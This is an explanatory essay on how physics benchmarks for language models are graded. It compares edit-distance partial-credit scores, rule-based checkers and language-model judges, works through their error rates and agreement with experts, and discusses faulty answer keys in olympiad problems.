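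A benchmark is mostly for telling models apart, so a better test is how clearly each score separates two of them. This depends on the gap between their scores divided by the uncertainty of the gap:

z = (score of A − score of B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ is the standard deviation from the bootstrap. Since z grows with the square root of the number of problems, the squared ratio of the two z-scores shows how many times more problems plain accuracy would need to separate the models equally well. If the claim held for comparisons between models, the ratio would be about 3.

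| Pair | z with EED | z with accuracy | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics students and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.46 | 8.77 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (high) | 1.28 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| o3 (high) and o4-mini (high) | 1.81 | 1.98 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini (high) and DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 4.98 | 4.51 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 | 6.56 | 5.28 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 4.96 | 3.80 | 1.7 |
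| GPT-4o and QwQ-32B | 7.43 | 4.58 | 2.6 |

These ratios are calculated from the means and standard deviations in the PHYBench paper, which does not report the ratios itself. The calculation uses the paper's formula for comparing models, which assumes that the errors in the two models' scores are independent. That is doubtful, because the models answered the same problems. If both do badly on the same problems, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, and the gap between them will be more certain than the formula suggests. This effect may be stronger for one scoring method than for the other, so accounting for it could raise or lower the ratios. Resampling the problems and recording the gap each time would avoid the assumption.

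Even so, the ratios are mostly well below 3. The ratio for Gemini and o3 is 2.9, but it means little because their accuracies are so close. If o3's accuracy were one point lower and its EED score the same, the ratio would be 1.3.

Partial credit seems to help distinguish weak models. Qiu and colleagues predicted this with a simple model of a test, in which each AI model has an ability and each problem has a difficulty. With right-or-wrong scoring, a model scores nothing on problems beyond its ability, so all weak models end up near zero on a hard test. With partial credit, the score falls gradually as difficulty increases. The prediction assumes that a weaker model's wrong answers are further from the key, and the last row of the table is consistent with this. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B had accuracies of 6.9% and 1.6%, and their wrong answers earned about 9 and 3 points on average. But some of QwQ's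 low partial credit could come from answers that the grader failed to parse.

EED score and accuracy rank most models in nearly the same order. The top nine models are the same on both, and only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), which are almost tied, swap places. Further down, OpenAI's o1 is tenth by EED and 14th by accuracy, while o3-mini (low) is 12th and 15th. These two models' wrong answers earned about 19 points on average, compared with 12 for GPT-4.1. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether they made smaller mistakes than GPT-4.1 or the grader rejected more of their correct answers.

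### Extending the score to other answers

EED handles only formulas, which is enough for PHYBench, but CMPhysBench, the condensed matter benchmark, also has equations, tuples, intervals and numbers. Wang and colleagues built a version that covers them, Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED). The CMPhysBench dataset page acknowledges the EED metric and the PHYBench team's open-source code.

SEED turns each type of answer into something it can compare:

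- For an equation, it subtracts one side from the other and compares the resulting expressions.
- For a tuple, it matches the components and averages their scores.
- For an interval, it multiplies each endpoint by a symbol for "open" or "closed" and averages the scores of the two endpoints.
- For a number, it converts units, reads scientific notation and allows a relative tolerance.

It also adds nodes for matrices, derivatives and inequalities. Integrals whose limits contain variables, and sums inside other sums, remain difficult.

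Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with electrons in a metal that can hop on and off an impurity atom. The problem asks for an equation for a Green's function, a quantity that describes how an electron gets from one place to another. In simplified notation the key is

(ω − ε)G = VG_d

where G and G_d are two Green's functions, V is the strength of the hopping, ε is the energy of an electron in the metal and ω is an energy variable. One wrong answer has an extra term on the left. Another is just 0 = VG_d, which has lost the left side altogether. EED gives both of them 100.

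All three equations have the same right side, so EED's code probably compares only what comes after the equals sign. This works for PHYBench, where an answer such as T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l has only a label on the left. PHYBench's rules exclude other equations, so this is a slightly unfair test of EED, but it shows what can happen when someone reuses a grader on a different kind of answer.

SEED gives the two wrong equations scores of 52 and 0. With all terms moved to one side, the answer key has 13 nodes. The first answer is one edit away from the key, and Wang and colleagues calculate its score as 60 − 100 × 1/13. The second is nine edits away, which is more than 60% of the key's node count, so it scores 0.

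The rule for equations can fail too. Subtracting the sides of A = B gives A − B, but B = A gives B − A, which is a different expression. Unless the code checks for such equivalent forms, a model that swaps the sides of the correct equation or multiplies both by 2 will lose at least 40 points.

If the code follows the interval rule literally, the penalty for wrongly excluding an endpoint depends on that endpoint's value, even when both endpoint values are correct. If the excluded endpoint is 3, the grader compares 3 × closed with 3 × open. This is one edit in three nodes, which scores 27, and averaging with the other endpoint gives 63. If the endpoint is 1, SymPy drops the 1 and leaves only the symbol, so the endpoint scores 0 and the interval 50. If the endpoint is 0, both products are 0 and the wrong answer gets full marks. Zero is a common endpoint in physics because many quantities can't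 be negative.

The edit-distance formula gives no partial credit when the answer is a single number and that number is wrong. A number is a tree with one node, so replacing it makes r equal to 1 and the score 0. When the wrong number is part of a long formula, the answer loses only a few points beyond the 40 deducted from every wrong answer.

### A lifetime four times too long

One of CMPhysBench's published examples asks for the lifetime of a particle of mass M that decays into two identical particles of mass m. If μ is the strength of the interaction, the key is

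τ = (8πM/μ²) / √(1 − 4m²/M²)

Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right. Wang and colleagues report that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both answered with 32 in place of 8. Both models missed a factor of 2 that arises because the two new particles are identical. This factor is squared, so the lifetime they gave is four times too long. SEED gave each answer 77.5.

An examiner who had read the derivations might well give a similar mark, because only one factor is missing. But a lifetime four times too long is wrong as a prediction for an experiment.

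A score of 77.5 should also be impossible, because the published formula gives every wrong answer less than 60. One possible explanation is that the code split "τ = …" into two parts, as it would for a tuple, and averaged their scores. SymPy can simplify the key to

8πM²/(μ²√(M² − 4m²))

which has 20 nodes. One wrong number then gives 60 − 5 = 55, and the average of 55 and 100 is exactly 77.5. This is only a guess, and running the released code on the two answers would be the way to check it. If it's right, a model could get 50 points for writing the name of the quantity. That can't happen on most problems, because the best model, Grok 4, averaged only 36 points, and experts judged 28.9% of its answers correct.

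SEED scores are typically five to nine points higher than the percentage of answers that experts marked correct, but the two correlate well (see the next section).

### What the distance ignores

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that EED treats all nodes equally and doesn't check dimensions. In the string problem from the first section, for example, it treats all 14 nodes of the key, 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, equally.

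| Response | What is wrong with it | EED score |
|---|---|---|
| 2mg + 2mv₀²/l | The coefficient is half what it should be | 53 |
| 2mg − 4mv₀²/l | The tension falls as the ball moves faster | 53 |
| 2mg + 4mv₀³/l | It adds a force to something that isn't a force | 53 |
| 19.6m + 4mv₀²/l | Nothing, near the Earth's surface and in SI units | 46 |

These scores take the formulas as written. SymPy may factor them first, which would change the numbers somewhat.

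The first three responses are each one edit from the key, so they get the same score. A physicist would probably mark the third most harshly, because its dimensions are wrong. The fourth gets the lowest score even though its tension is correct. PHYBench's ban on decimals justifies rejecting it, but a score meant to measure understanding shouldn't rank it below the other three.

Qiu and colleagues suggest adding a check of dimensions. The benchmark's developers would have to store the dimensions of every symbol, which would be fairly easy because they already define each symbol in the question. They would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a dimensional error.

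EED also ignores how a formula behaves in limiting cases. Physicists often test a result by setting a variable to zero or making it very large. The relativistic kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², for example, should be zero for a particle at rest. The answer (γ + 1)mc² fails this test because it gives 2mc², but it differs from the key in only one node out of 19 (with γ written out in terms of v and c), so it scores about 55. The Newtonian formula ½mv² passes the test and is very accurate at everyday speeds, but its tree is so different from the key's that it scores 0.

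The number of nodes in a term is also a poor guide to its physical importance. In the formula for the electric potential, the external field's term grows with the distance r, while the other two shrink.

| Omitted term | Nodes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| External field | 6 | 5.6 | 43 |
| Charge | 12 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Dipole | 14 | 10.4 | 28 |

Far from the charge, almost all of the potential comes from the external field and almost none from the dipole. But an answer that omits the external field term loses the fewest points, because that term is the shortest.

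Partial credit doesn't fix false rejections either. If the key is Q/(4πε₀r) and a symbolic check fails to match it with the correct answer kQ/r, that answer scores 2 at most, far less than one with the wrong coefficient would. The key has 12 nodes and the response has 6, so turning one into the other takes at least six deletions and one replacement.

Other false rejections are harder to spot because they earn partial credit. A correct answer that scores 45 looks like one that is only nearly correct, and a benchmark average doesn't distinguish the two. Ansari and colleagues therefore ignored partial scores when they audited PHYBench, and counted an answer as accepted only if it scored 100.

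### Other ways to measure a near miss

Partial credit for formulas predates PHYBench and comes partly from symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Researchers need to know how close the program's formula is to the true law. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) proposed measuring this with a normalised edit distance between SymPy trees, using the same algorithm that PHYBench later used.

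More recent work in that field combines edit distance with other measures or replaces it. *SymbolicArena* (2026) gives an equivalent formula a score of 1 and any other formula at most 0.5:

score = 0.5 × (S × F_v × F_o)^(1/3)

Here S is the similarity of the trees, and F_v and F_o measure how well the formula's variables and operators match the correct ones. Because the three are multiplied, a formula with none of the right variables scores zero, even if its tree has a similar shape. However, a wrong coefficient or a misplaced factor of 2 doesn't affect F_v or F_o. The answer 2L sin 2ωt has all the right variables and operators, so it would score just under 0.5.

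*ERBench* (2026) reports edit distance but describes it as less intuitive than counting shared subexpressions. Its example compares (x + y) × z with (x + y) + z. Both contain the subexpressions x, y, z and x + y, and each full expression also counts as one. They therefore share four of six distinct subexpressions, for a score of 0.67.

Unlike edit distance, this measure depends on where in the formula the mistake is. If the key is 2L sin ωt, the answers 3L sin ωt and 2L sin 2ωt are each one edit away and get the same EED score. The first shares five of nine subexpressions with the key, or 0.56. The second shares only four of ten, because the extra 2 also changes the sine that contains it. A wrong frequency therefore loses more credit than a wrong amplitude. That seems reasonable for an oscillation, but the measure compares only the structure of the formulas, so in another formula the deeper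 mistake could be the less important one.

A third approach compares the formulas' values instead of their trees. *Quantifying Behavioral Dissimilarity Between Mathematical Expressions* (2024) defines such a distance and reports that it consistently outperforms edit distance in symbolic regression, with similar or less computation. As with spot evaluation, the results depend on the range of values chosen for the variables. At everyday speeds, such a measure would rate ½mv² as very close to (γ − 1)mc² and (γ + 1)mc² as far from it, while EED ranks them the other way round.

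## Language-model judges and their agreement with human experts

A judge is a language model that compares a response with the answer key and returns a verdict. It can accept correct answers that fixed code rejects, because its input includes the problem as well as the two answers. In an example from *UGPhysics*, the key is χ₀hν/kT and a model's answer is χ₀(E₂ − E₁)/kT. The answer is correct because hν equals E₂ − E₁ in that problem, but a symbolic check treats these quantities as unrelated variables and rejects it.

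No result like the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often a language-model judge accepts a wrong answer, so the only way to find its error rates is to compare its verdicts with those of physicists.

### What a judge reads

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, printed the whole prompt for the judge in their benchmark of textbook and olympiad problems. The judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it receives:

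- the problem
- the official solution
- the official final answer
- the model's full solution
- the final answer extracted from that solution

The judge must reply TRUE or FALSE and then justify the verdict in a sentence or two. The justification can't improve the verdict because it comes afterward, but a model that reasons before replying may already have worked through the comparison.

Most of the prompt specifies how lenient the judge should be. The judge should accept an answer that replaces a constant with its value, such as 19.6m + 4mv₀²/l for the string tension, which PHYBench's rules exclude. It should also accept a short phrase that names the right concept. If the reference answer is "tidal forces", the judge should accept "differential gravitational pull from the companion" and reject "radiation pressure".

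The numerical guidelines are less convincing. The prompt allows an error of about 2% on order-of-magnitude estimates, which is oddly strict, since physicists usually accept such estimates within a factor of two or three. Under another guideline, two numbers count as equivalent if they round to the same value at the key's precision. Taken literally, this rule would let a key of 2 m match anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m, an error of up to 25%. The prompt also allows equivalent sign conventions, which is sensible for quantities such as work but could lead the judge to accept an ordinary sign error.

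One of the prompt's examples of equivalent units is "20 kT" and "2e4 T", where kT means kiloteslas. In thermal physics, 20 kT would normally mean 20 times Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. A judge can use the problem to determine which meaning applies, but the benchmark designer would have to specify it for a unit converter.

Reading the full solution helps a judge when the final formula uses a convention stated earlier. But a long, confident derivation may make the judge more likely to accept a wrong result. Wang and colleagues mention verbosity as a known source of bias in language-model judges. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by prompting the judge to ignore the derivation and compare only the final answers.

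### Rules first, then a judge

A two-stage grader checks every response with a rule-based program, then sends the ones it rejects to a language-model judge. *UGPhysics* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. The paper combines the two stages because, it argues, code compares numbers accurately but can't handle complicated answers, while language models are flexible but unreliable at arithmetic.

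The effect on the error rates is easy to calculate. Let FR₁ and FA₁ be the false rejection and false acceptance rates of the rules, and FR₂ and FA₂ those of the judge on the responses it receives. A correct answer fails only if both stages reject it, whereas a wrong answer passes if either stage accepts it:

FR = FR₁ × FR₂

FA = FA₁ + (1 − FA₁)FA₂

Suppose the rules reject 70% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, and the judge's corresponding rates are 5% and 3%. The combined grader then rejects 3.5% of correct answers and accepts 4.0% of wrong ones. Adding a judge can never lower the false-acceptance rate (FA), so the rules need to be strict. The UGPhysics numeric rule, as printed, ignores powers of ten, so it is a poor choice for this role.

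The division of labour is also less clear-cut than the argument suggests, because the judge reviews every rejection, including those of plain numbers. The judge is worse at arithmetic than the code, yet it can accept a wrong number that the code correctly rejected. For example, a rule with a 1% tolerance rejects the small-angle answer to the 30° pendulum problem, but GPT-4o might accept it as close enough. The effective tolerance then depends on GPT-4o's judgement instead of the rule. One remedy would be to treat the code's verdict as final whenever it has read both answers as numbers in the same unit, and send only the other rejections to the judge.

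In *UGPhysics*, rules first check each part of a multi-part answer separately and reject the whole answer if any part is wrong. GPT-4o then receives all the parts in a single prompt, with worked examples and instructions to watch for physical constants and for quantities that the problem defines as equal. Using one prompt saves money, but a judge that checks four formulas at once may miss a mistake in one of them.

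The UGPhysics team tested the grader by labelling 100 randomly chosen responses by hand, and the grader agreed with 98 of the labels. With only 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 93% to 99%. The 2% disagreement rate looks much better than the 12% error rate that the paper quotes for OlympiadBench's grading of physics problems, although the two figures come from different problems.

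Agreement can also make a grader look better than it is when most answers are wrong. Of the 31 models tested on UGPhysics, 15 scored below 20%. If 20% of the sampled answers were correct, a grader that rejected everything would agree with people 80% of the time. The same 98% agreement could then mean a false rejection rate (FR) of 10%, if both disagreements were among the 20 correct answers, or a false acceptance rate (FA) of 2.5%, if both were among the 80 wrong ones.

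The labels recorded whether a response matched the answer key, not whether it was correct. This is the appropriate test of a grader, but it can't detect errors in the key.

### The same answers at 11% and 37%

Chen and colleagues adapted the UGPhysics rules for StudyBench, adding an answer type for short phrases and code that sends each part of a multi-part answer to the right rule. To see how much the judge changes, they took 24 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at each of 280 olympiad sub-problems, for a total of 6,720 judgements.

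| Outcome | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accepted | 739 | 11.0% |
| Rules rejected, judge accepted | 1,753 | 26.1% |
| Both rejected | 4,228 | 62.9% |

Qwen3-8B scores 11% when graded by the rules alone and 37% when the judge is added. Readers could form very different ideas of what the model can do depending on which score they saw.

Without using human labels, Chen and colleagues calculate that the rules accept 739 of the 2,492 correct answers, a recall of 29.65%. This calculation treats every verdict by the judge as right. They also give the rules a precision of 1, meaning that everything the rules accept is correct. They acknowledge that the precision is an assumption, because the judge never saw the 739 answers that the rules accepted.

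The recall figure may be wrong, but the rules almost certainly reject many correct answers. The table below shows what would happen if some of the judge's 1,753 acceptances were mistakes and all the other verdicts were right.

| Judge's acceptances that are mistakes | True accuracy | Correct answers that the rules reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 70% |
| 10% | 34% | 68% |
| 25% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 24% | 54% |

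Even if half of the answers that only the judge accepted were wrong, the rules would still reject more than half of the correct answers. For the rules to reject only 10% of correct answers, the judge would have to be wrong about 95% of the answers that only it accepted. The model's accuracy is much less certain. It could be anywhere from the low twenties to the high thirties in percent, depending on how far one trusts DeepSeek.

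The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' audit of PHYBench also blamed the grader for most of the rejections they reviewed. But rule-based graders can do better. Nusrat's grader made very few false rejections on radiation calculations, where every answer is a number with a unit and the prompt asks for both.

Answer type explains much of the difference. In StudyBench, the rules and the judge almost always agreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The answers that the rules rejected but the judge accepted were mostly equations, intervals, numbers, tuples and short phrases. Some used k where the key had k_B, or wrote an interval as an inequality. In one record, the key for the force on a charge at the tip of a charged cone is F = ∞. A model that answered "the force diverges" would be right, but its answer would contain no equation for the rules to compare.

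When a language-model judge accepts an answer that a rule-based grader rejected, it is sometimes changing the grading policy rather than correcting a mistake. For example, if the rules allow a 1% error and an answer is off by 1.5%, the rule-based grader correctly rejects it, and a judge that accepts it is applying a looser tolerance.

The sample is also unusual, because StudyBench keeps only olympiad problems that Qwen3-8B failed to solve completely in eight attempts. If a grader can't recognise the correct answer to a problem, the model appears to fail every time, so this filter tends to collect problems that are hard to grade. Chen and colleagues then gave the model hints from textbooks and kept a problem only if the model solved it at least once. This step removes problems on which the grader rejects every answer, but not those on which it rejects most correct answers. The rules would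 probably do better on randomly chosen physics problems.

### How errors add up over attempts and parts

A judge's small error rate on single answers can become a large one in the published score. One of StudyBench's measures gives credit for a sub-problem if the grader accepts any of eight attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 3% of wrong answers. If its errors are independent, a model that gets the sub-problem wrong all eight times has a 1 − 0.97⁸ = 22% chance of receiving credit. In practice a model often repeats the same wrong answer and the judge repeats its verdict, so the real figure should lie between 3% and 22%.

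False rejections add up over the sub-problems of a problem. StudyBench's stricter measure requires a single attempt to get every sub-problem right, and its olympiad problems have about three sub-problems each. With a false-rejection rate of 3.5% per sub-problem, the grader would reject about 10% of the attempts that solved all three. Allowing eight attempts partly offsets this, but only if the model can solve the whole problem more than once.

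Requiring every part to be correct also magnifies differences between judges. If one judge accepts 80% of a model's answers to individual parts and another accepts 90%, they will accept about 51% and 73% of three-part problems, which widens the gap between them from 10 points to 22.

### Strict and liberal scores

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) separates the code and the judge into two layers. The strict layer uses only fixed rules to match multiple-choice letters, numbers within a tolerance, or equivalent formulas. The liberal layer uses a yes-or-no verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. On PhysReason and PhysUniBench, two of the four benchmarks with open-ended answers, Sonnet judges each part separately, and a problem counts as correct only if every part passes. On the other two, OlympiadBench and Yang's own PhysOlym-A, it judges the whole problem against the full official solution.

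The true score is supposed to lie between the scores from the two layers. On PhysOlym-A, a set of 500 olympiad problems, these differ by only 4.7 points. This small gap isn't reassuring, because Yang found that liberal scores differ considerably from judge to judge. He had Qwen3-32B, an open model, judge the same benchmarks with the same prompts. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model before and after he trained it on physics problems.

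| Benchmark | Before, Sonnet | After, Sonnet | Before, Qwen | After, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 49.1% | 51.9% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 52.2% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 40.2% |

Qwen is the more lenient judge in every comparison. On PhysOlym-A, it raises the trained model's score by 14.6 points and more than triples the original model's score. The choice of judge therefore affects scores far more than the 4.7-point gap between the strict and liberal layers would suggest.

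Training raises the score on every benchmark under both judges, as Yang emphasises, but the size of the improvement differs a lot between the judges. On PhysReason it falls from 8.3 points under Sonnet to 2.8 under Qwen, and on PhysUniBench from 1.7 to a negligible 0.2. On OlympiadBench it grows from 6.1 to 11.4, although Yang had to generate new responses for the Qwen figure.

Format may be part of the explanation. Yang reports that the original model sometimes failed to commit to a final answer and that training fixed this. A lenient judge might accept an answer that appears only in the working, which would help the original model more than the trained one. This would fit the results on three of the four benchmarks, but not OlympiadBench.

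Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. On PhysReason, the trained model beats the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B by 32.2% to 25.1% when Sonnet is the judge, but loses to it when Qwen3-32B is the judge. Across all the models Yang tested, this change of judge raised scores by up to 37 points, and the increase varied by model.

In Yang's main results table, the model LLaVA-OneVision scores 7.2% on PhysOlym-A and InternVL3 scores 4.0%. According to a footnote, the lenient judge graded the first model and Sonnet graded the second, so the scores don't show that LLaVA-OneVision is better.

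Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the models being tested, so it judged its own answers. It has the highest score on PhysOlym-A, 33.4%. Comparing an answer with a key leaves less room for bias than choosing the better of two essays, but Sonnet might still be more likely to accept answers in its own notation and phrasing. A simple way to check would be to have a different judge mark all the models' answers.

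Yang measures how often two judges agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Sonnet and GPT-4o had a κ of 0.44 on 50 problems. If each accepted a quarter of the answers, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and this κ would mean they agreed on 79%. The κ between Sonnet and Qwen3-32B ranged from 0.24 to 0.82, depending on the benchmark and the model. The 98% agreement with people in *UGPhysics* would correspond to a κ of about 0.94 if a fifth of the answers were correct.

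A low κ between two judges means that at least one of them makes a lot of mistakes, but it doesn't show which. Yang had people grade 100 problems to help bound how much Sonnet's grading inflates the scores. He also calls the reported scores conservative because the other two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen, accepted more answers, but this only compares the judges with each other. The scores are accurate if Sonnet's acceptances are right and the extra ones are wrong, but too low if the extra ones are right.

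Yang released the individual verdicts and the prompts, so other researchers can at least recalculate his scores after Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5. This is good practice for any benchmark that uses a model as a judge, because a commercial model may become unavailable, whereas a SymPy script will give the same verdict in ten years if someone keeps the right version of the library.

### Voting and shared errors

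If one judge is unreliable, an obvious response is to ask three and take the majority verdict. When each judge is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, a large improvement for three times as many model calls. But judges can make the same mistakes because they receive the same prompt and answer key and were trained on similar text. Suppose half of each judge's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, such as a vague line about rounding in the prompt. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, almost always because of these shared errors, and adding more judges would not remove the shared errors.

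A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone. If one judge has an error rate of 5%, two others have error rates of 20%, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time. In Yang's results, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were both more lenient than Sonnet, so they would often outvote it in a three-way vote. If Sonnet was right to be strict, the vote would accept more wrong answers than Sonnet does.

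Running the same judge twice is an even weaker check. It reveals verdicts that change at random, but not errors the judge makes every time, such as misreading ħ as h.

Code and language models fail in more varied ways. SymPy rejects "the force diverges" because it can't parse the phrase, and a language model may accept 1.03 for 1.00 because the numbers look similar. This is a good argument for two-stage graders, which accept an answer if either the code or the language model accepts it. A benchmark designer more worried about false acceptances could require both to accept, and send the disagreements to a physicist. StudyBench's test would have produced at least 1,753 disagreements, about a quarter of all the judgements, so this would only be practical for a sample.

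### Correlation with expert ratings

Wang and colleagues used CMPhysBench to compare SEED, their partial-credit score based on edit distance, with a GPT-4o judge, the OlympiadBench rules and xVerify, a small language model trained only to find the final answer in a long response and decide whether it matches the key. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each grader's scores and experts' ratings. This measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same responses, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

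| Grader | Type of verdict | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o judge | Right or wrong | 0.56 |
| xVerify | Right or wrong | 0.51 |
| OlympiadBench rules | Right or wrong | 0.41 |

SEED seems to win easily, but how much this means depends on how the experts rated the responses. If they gave marks on a scale, a grader that can only say right or wrong is at a disadvantage. Suppose the experts' marks are all different and a judge accepts exactly the responses with the highest marks. It has made no mistakes, but it gives the same verdict to a nearly correct answer and a hopeless one, so its correlation with the experts can be at most

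√(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of responses that it accepts. This is 0.87 if the judge accepts half of them and 0.75 if it accepts a quarter. Against a ceiling of 0.75, GPT-4o's 0.56 looks much more respectable.

If the experts only marked responses right or wrong, a perfect judge would score 1, and 0.56 would be poor. For example, a judge that wrongly rejected 5 of 25 correct answers and wrongly accepted 14 of 75 wrong ones would score about 0.56. It would agree with the experts on 81% of the answers, only slightly more than the 75% for a grader that rejected everything.

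Wang and colleagues don't give the rating scale behind these correlations, and they describe the sample only as "a diverse set of model responses". Elsewhere they report an expert-labelled accuracy for every model, which suggests that experts marked answers right or wrong. SEED could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with such marks, because most wrong answers on this benchmark are so far from the key that they score 0. Its high correlation therefore doesn't show whether the experts used right-or-wrong marks or a finer scale.

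It also matters who chose the responses. If the experts gave partial credit, a sample full of nearly correct responses would favour a score that also gives partial credit over a judge that must mark each one right or wrong. Because Wang and colleagues invented SEED, an independent comparison on a random sample would be more convincing.

A correlation can't show whether a grader is too generous either, because adding 10 points to every score would leave the ranking and the correlation unchanged. SEED tends to give models higher scores than the experts do. FR and FA would be more useful for correcting a benchmark score than any of the numbers in the table.

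xVerify's low score is a bit surprising, because a model trained to compare answers should do it better than a general-purpose one. Wang and colleagues note that xVerify's developers reported strong accuracy on mathematics and short answers. Green's functions and sums over spins may be too different from its training data. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that neither xVerify nor GPT-4o explicitly checks whether one formula can be transformed into the other. They ran the comparison in 2025, and newer judges may well do better.

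Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers into eight types of error, such as misused concepts and mathematical mistakes. These results should be read with caution, because classifying errors is harder than deciding whether an answer matches a key. In addition, the published counts for two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, are identical in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying mistake.

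### How many expert labels a judge needs

CMPhysBench may already have produced the data for a much better test of language-model judges. Wang and colleagues evaluated 18 models on 520 questions and reported an expert-labelled accuracy for each model. If the experts marked every answer, there are 9,360 physics responses with a human verdict. Anyone with those labels could run a new judge on the same responses and count its false rejections and false acceptances.

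Smaller sets can work, but 100 responses are too few. Measuring a false-rejection rate (FR) of about 10% to within 3 points takes nearly 400 correct answers. If the model's accuracy is 25%, getting that many correct answers means labelling about 1,500 responses.

Sampling according to what the grader did is more efficient. StudyBench's 6,720 judgements fall into three groups, and physicists could label 200 responses from each. The error rates in the third column below are invented to illustrate what they might find.

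| Group | Judgements | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accepted | 739 | 2% | 15 |
| Judge accepted | 1,753 | 10% | 175 |
| Both rejected | 4,228 | 3% | 127 |

The grader accepted 2,492 answers. Subtracting the 190 false acceptances and adding the 127 false rejections gives 2,429 correct answers, or 36% of the total. The grader therefore rejected 127 of the 2,429 correct answers (FR = 5.2%) and accepted 190 of the 4,291 incorrect ones (FA = 4.4%).

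The last group deserves the most labels. An error rate of 3% in a sample of 200 is only six responses, so the true rate for the group could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. Because the group is so large, that range corresponds to about 60 to 270 false rejections and an FR of 2.5% to 10.5%. Teams are also most likely to skip this group, since checking a judge's acceptances seems more urgent than rereading thousands of answers that both stages have rejected.

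## Faults in the answer keys

A grader can compare two answers correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a copying error turned the key for the string tension into 2mg + 2mv₀²/l. Even with better algebra or a better judge, the grader would reject every correct response and accept any response with the same wrong coefficient.

A correct key can cause the same trouble if it is incomplete, for example if it contains only one of the two launch angles that give a projectile the same range. It can also cause trouble if it relies on a convention that the question doesn't state, as with the factor of four in the CritPt spin problem.

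### Two olympiad problems

Qiu and colleagues came across faulty keys in OlympiadBench while comparing it with PHYBench, and they describe two in detail.

The first is the soap bubble problem from the first section. Its instructions allow only the film's density ρₛ and thickness t, the bubble's radius R₀, the viscosity of air η and g. At the required air speed u, the drag balances the weight of the film plus any extra weight of the air inside:

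6πηR₀u = 4πR₀²ρₛtg + (4/3)πR₀³(ρᵢ − ρₐ)g

where ρᵢ and ρₐ are the densities of the air inside and outside. Surface tension γ raises the pressure inside by 4γ/R₀. With the numbers in the problem this is 10 pascals, so the air inside is only 0.01% denser than the air outside. Ignoring that difference removes the last term and leaves u = 2ρₛR₀gt/(3η), which is what the models answered. The key keeps the term, so it contains γ, ρₐ and the atmospheric pressure, none of which are on the list of permitted variables.

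A symbolic check therefore rejects an answer that follows the instructions and accepts one that ignores them. The fault is the mismatch between the key and the list. Qiu and colleagues say that the problem never mentions γ, but the introduction they reprint defines it.

The second is the dimensional-analysis problem from the section on symbolic answers, about the power P radiated by a charge q with acceleration a. The solution starts by assuming that

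P = aʷqˣcʸε₀ᶻ

and then finds the exponents that give the units of power. Only ε₀ contains kilograms, and it contains them as kg⁻¹, so z = −1. The amperes then cancel only if x = 2, and matching the metres and seconds gives w = 2 and y = −3. The power is therefore proportional to q²a²/(ε₀c³).

The benchmark stored the first line of this solution, instead of the last, as the answer key. SymPy would treat the four exponents as unknown variables, so no finished answer could match. Only a response that stopped at the starting assumption could pass.

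In both cases the physics in the original solution is correct. An examiner can read the whole solution and allow for an imprecise instruction, but an automated grader usually has only the stored answer.

### How common the faults are

To estimate how common such faults are, Qiu and colleagues randomly sampled 36 OlympiadBench physics problems with symbolic answers and judged 14 of them (39%) to be questionable.

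With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%. The 14 also include problems with ambiguous wording, where the key may be right under one reading. Qiu and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark, which they promoted partly for its careful verification. The two published cases are sound, but ambiguity is a matter of judgement, and an independent physicist might have counted fewer faults.

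In Ansari and colleagues' audit of PHYBench, physicists judged the question or the answer key to be at fault in 13 of 100 cases. The true number may be higher because they reviewed only 56 of the questions.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* reports a larger audit of the 67 problem templates in AtmosSci-Bench. Two language models reviewed the templates for badly posed problems, and two solved each problem without seeing the key. A template was flagged if both reviewers objected to it and the solvers either agreed on an answer that contradicted the key or disagreed with each other. Experts inspected the flagged templates and confirmed that 19 were faulty.

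| Benchmark | Sample | Faulty or doubtful | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 36 random problems with symbolic answers | 14 (39%) | Qiu and colleagues |
| AtmosSci-Bench | All 67 templates | 19 (28%) | Language models, then experts |
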